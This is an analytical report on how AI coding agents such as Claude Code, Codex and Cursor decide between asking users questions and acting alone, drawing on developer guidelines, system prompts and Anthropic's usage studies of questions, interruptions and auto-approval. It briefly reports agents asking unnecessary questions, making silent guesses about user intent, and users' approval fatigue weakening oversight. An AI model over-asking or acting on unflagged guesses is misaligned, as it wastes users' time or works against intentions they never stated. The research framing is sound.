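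Other products also reserve permission prompts for riskier actions. As of March 2026, Codex's Auto preset let the agent edit files and run commands in its working directory but required approval for edits elsewhere and for network access. The code editor Cursor also has a reviewing model. Cursor reports that the model blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that the agent can often find a safer way to continue. Only about 7% of chats in this mode lead to an interruption. That figure doesn't measure how often the agent guessed what the user wanted.

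### Developers' rules on when to ask

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic trains Claude to have. Claude is meant to look for the most plausible interpretation of a request, reading it neither too literally nor too liberally, and to ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity". The document also lists asking more questions than a simple agentic task needs as a habit that makes Claude annoying and less useful.

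The constitution also covers standards that users might not mention even if asked to spell out their goals. For example, a user probably wants Claude to keep to the programming language they are already using. This preference falls between a hidden requirement and an emergent one. The user has it from the start and would object immediately to a draft in another language, but wouldn't think to state it. Asking would settle the matter, but the agent can usually infer the answer from the existing code.

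OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) favours proceeding when a mistake would do little harm. If the user's intent is unclear, the model should try to give a robust answer or a safe guess, stating its assumptions and asking questions where appropriate. It should assume that users want roughly what a reasonable person would want, and avoid trivial questions. When it acts on the user's behalf, it should be more cautious and minimize any irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. If the user may have made a slip, such as leaving out a "not", the model should lean towards asking before it does anything with serious consequences.

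For larger tasks, OpenAI wants the agent and the user to agree on what the agent may do, what it may spend and when it must pause. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London, with everything booked through a saved account. The model replies with a list that includes non-stop flights, marked as an assumption, and a $4,000 budget that the user never mentioned. It asks for corrections before booking anything. The user studies of plan approval didn't test this design, in which the plan includes the agent's assumptions. OpenAI also warns that if the agent asks users to confirm trivial actions, they may get into the habit of confirming everything.

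Both companies want their models to settle small matters alone and consult the user on important ones, but they emphasize different parts of the value-of-information rule. In their sentence on clarification, Askell and colleagues tie asking to how ambiguous the request is, whereas OpenAI ties caution to how serious the consequences of a misunderstanding would be. As the earlier example of the newsletter and the salary report showed, an agent can't decide when to ask from ambiguity alone. Neither document gives a threshold, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave as it describes.

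A product's instructions can also affect whether its model asks or acts. nilenso's *Codex CLI vs Claude Code on autonomy* compares early-2026 system prompts, the standing instructions a product gives its model. Codex's prompt for GPT-5.2 told the model to keep going until it had completely resolved the task, and to make changes rather than propose them in a message unless the user clearly wanted a plan or a discussion. Claude Code's prompt encouraged the model to use its ask tool to clarify instructions, check assumptions and offer choices. Cursor's prompt told its command-line agent to state its assumptions and continue unless blocked. Google's Gemini CLI had separate instructions for sessions with and without a user present.

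The contrast between Codex and Claude Code has probably narrowed since then, because Claude Code's default mode now discourages questions and Codex is getting a new way to ask them. An agent's prompt also may not show how readily it will ask. The prompt for GPT-5.2-Codex, a version of GPT-5.2 for coding, lacked the passages on persistence, and nilenso infers that OpenAI had trained the behaviour into the model instead.

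### How often Claude Code asks, and why

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude's questions and users' interruptions by the complexity of the user's goal, using 500,000 real interactive Claude Code sessions. The researchers divided sessions into turns, each lasting from when Claude starts work until it finishes, it asks a question, or the user interrupts. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions, so Claude did the classification, and they could check its labels only against internal data, where possible.

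Claude asked for clarification more often as goals became more complex, and its questions increased faster than users' interruptions. On the most complex goals, Claude asked in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%, according to *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a post by Cosmic, which sells AI agents. Anthropic reports that Claude asked more than twice as often on these goals as on the simplest ones, so the rate on the simplest was below 8.2%.

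These rates are per turn, and the rates per task would be higher. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a typical session has about four turns. If each turn were independent and had a 16.4% chance of containing a question, a session of that length would contain at least one question about half the time (1 − 0.836⁴ ≈ 0.51).

Anthropic takes the increase as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. But complex tasks involve more decisions, so an agent that asked about a fixed share of its decisions, chosen at random, would produce the same pattern. Users may also turn on plan mode more often for complex work, and the model asks more questions in that mode.

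Claude also grouped the reasons for stopping, using 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. The table gives the most common reasons Claude stopped. The last column is an interpretation, not part of the study.

| Reason Claude stopped | Share | What the user has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | A preference, which may be hidden or emergent |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | A fact |
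| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Usually a hidden requirement |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | Access |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | Permission, or a correction |

At least a third of the stops were for facts or access, which the agent could need even when the user knew exactly what they wanted. The largest group is the hardest to interpret because the log records the same selection whether a user shown two database designs already preferred one, formed a preference by comparing them, or didn't care. The ask tool also presents its questions as choices, so some attempts to clarify a vague request may have been counted in the first row. Leaving approvals aside, the share of stops that drew out an unstated requirement could be anywhere from well under 13% to 48%.

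Users most often interrupted Claude to provide missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Some of these interruptions probably supplied hidden requirements that Claude should have asked about, while others corrected ordinary mistakes. Only 5% of interruptions were to change the requirements midway. This is the study's closest measure of emergent requirements, and it is probably too low because it excludes users who waited for the finished result and then asked for something different, although it may also include requirements that users had all along and remembered late.

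### Approvals and interruptions with experience

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had reached 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop checking each action in advance and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. This fits both trends, but other explanations do too. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time of the study, so part of the first increase may come from people discovering the setting that turns it off. Users who have turned off the prompts can no longer redirect the agent by refusing an action, so they have to interrupt it. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks,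 which need more correction.

The most experienced users were also unusually heavy users, who may have differed from other newcomers from the start. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day.

Approval fatigue could explain the rise in automatic approval too. The increase in interruptions suggests that some users were paying attention, but even experienced users interrupted only about 9% of turns, and the logs don't show whether anyone was watching the rest. Some interruptions had little to do with supervision, since 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because the user already had enough help. The averages also don't show whether the users who approved everything automatically were the ones who interrupted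 more.

Another set of Claude Code records doesn't resolve this. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* reports that 83% of the longest 0.1% of turns had little human involvement, compared with 9% of turns outside the longest tenth. But the analysis ends a turn when the user steps in, so a long turn will almost inevitably have little involvement. It's also impossible to tell from the records whether a user was interrupting or adding context.

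### Judging questions and guesses from usage logs

A log can show that an agent asked a question, but not whether the answer was already in the code or would have changed the work. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Silent guesses are even harder to study because the agent doesn't stop, so there is no event to count. A log also doesn't show what the user wanted, unlike a benchmark in which details were deliberately left out of the requests. A user's later correction can reveal a bad guess, but users have to notice the mistake first, and being asked questions may make them more willing to accept faulty work.

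Anthropic's June 2026 study comes closer to measuring what agents decide for themselves. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed them to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work.

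Claude therefore made about 30% of the decisions about what to do. Some of these were probably guesses about things the user cared about, and others were choices the user was glad to leave to Claude. Anthropic doesn't report how often Claude asked first, but it does report that Claude took about 12 actions per prompt for users rated as experts and five for novices. Clearer requests may let an agent work longer without checking in, but the result is partly circular because the expertise rating depended partly on how precisely the user gave directions.

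The product also affects how often an agent asks. nilenso informally observed that Claude Code behaved differently when it ran with Codex's system prompt. The February figures come from a period when manual approval was the default. If Claude Code now asks fewer questions, the cause could be auto mode's nudge to keep going rather than a better understanding of requests. To separate the two, a developer could keep the model the same, turn the nudge on for a random half of sessions, and compare how much work users later corrected or threw away.
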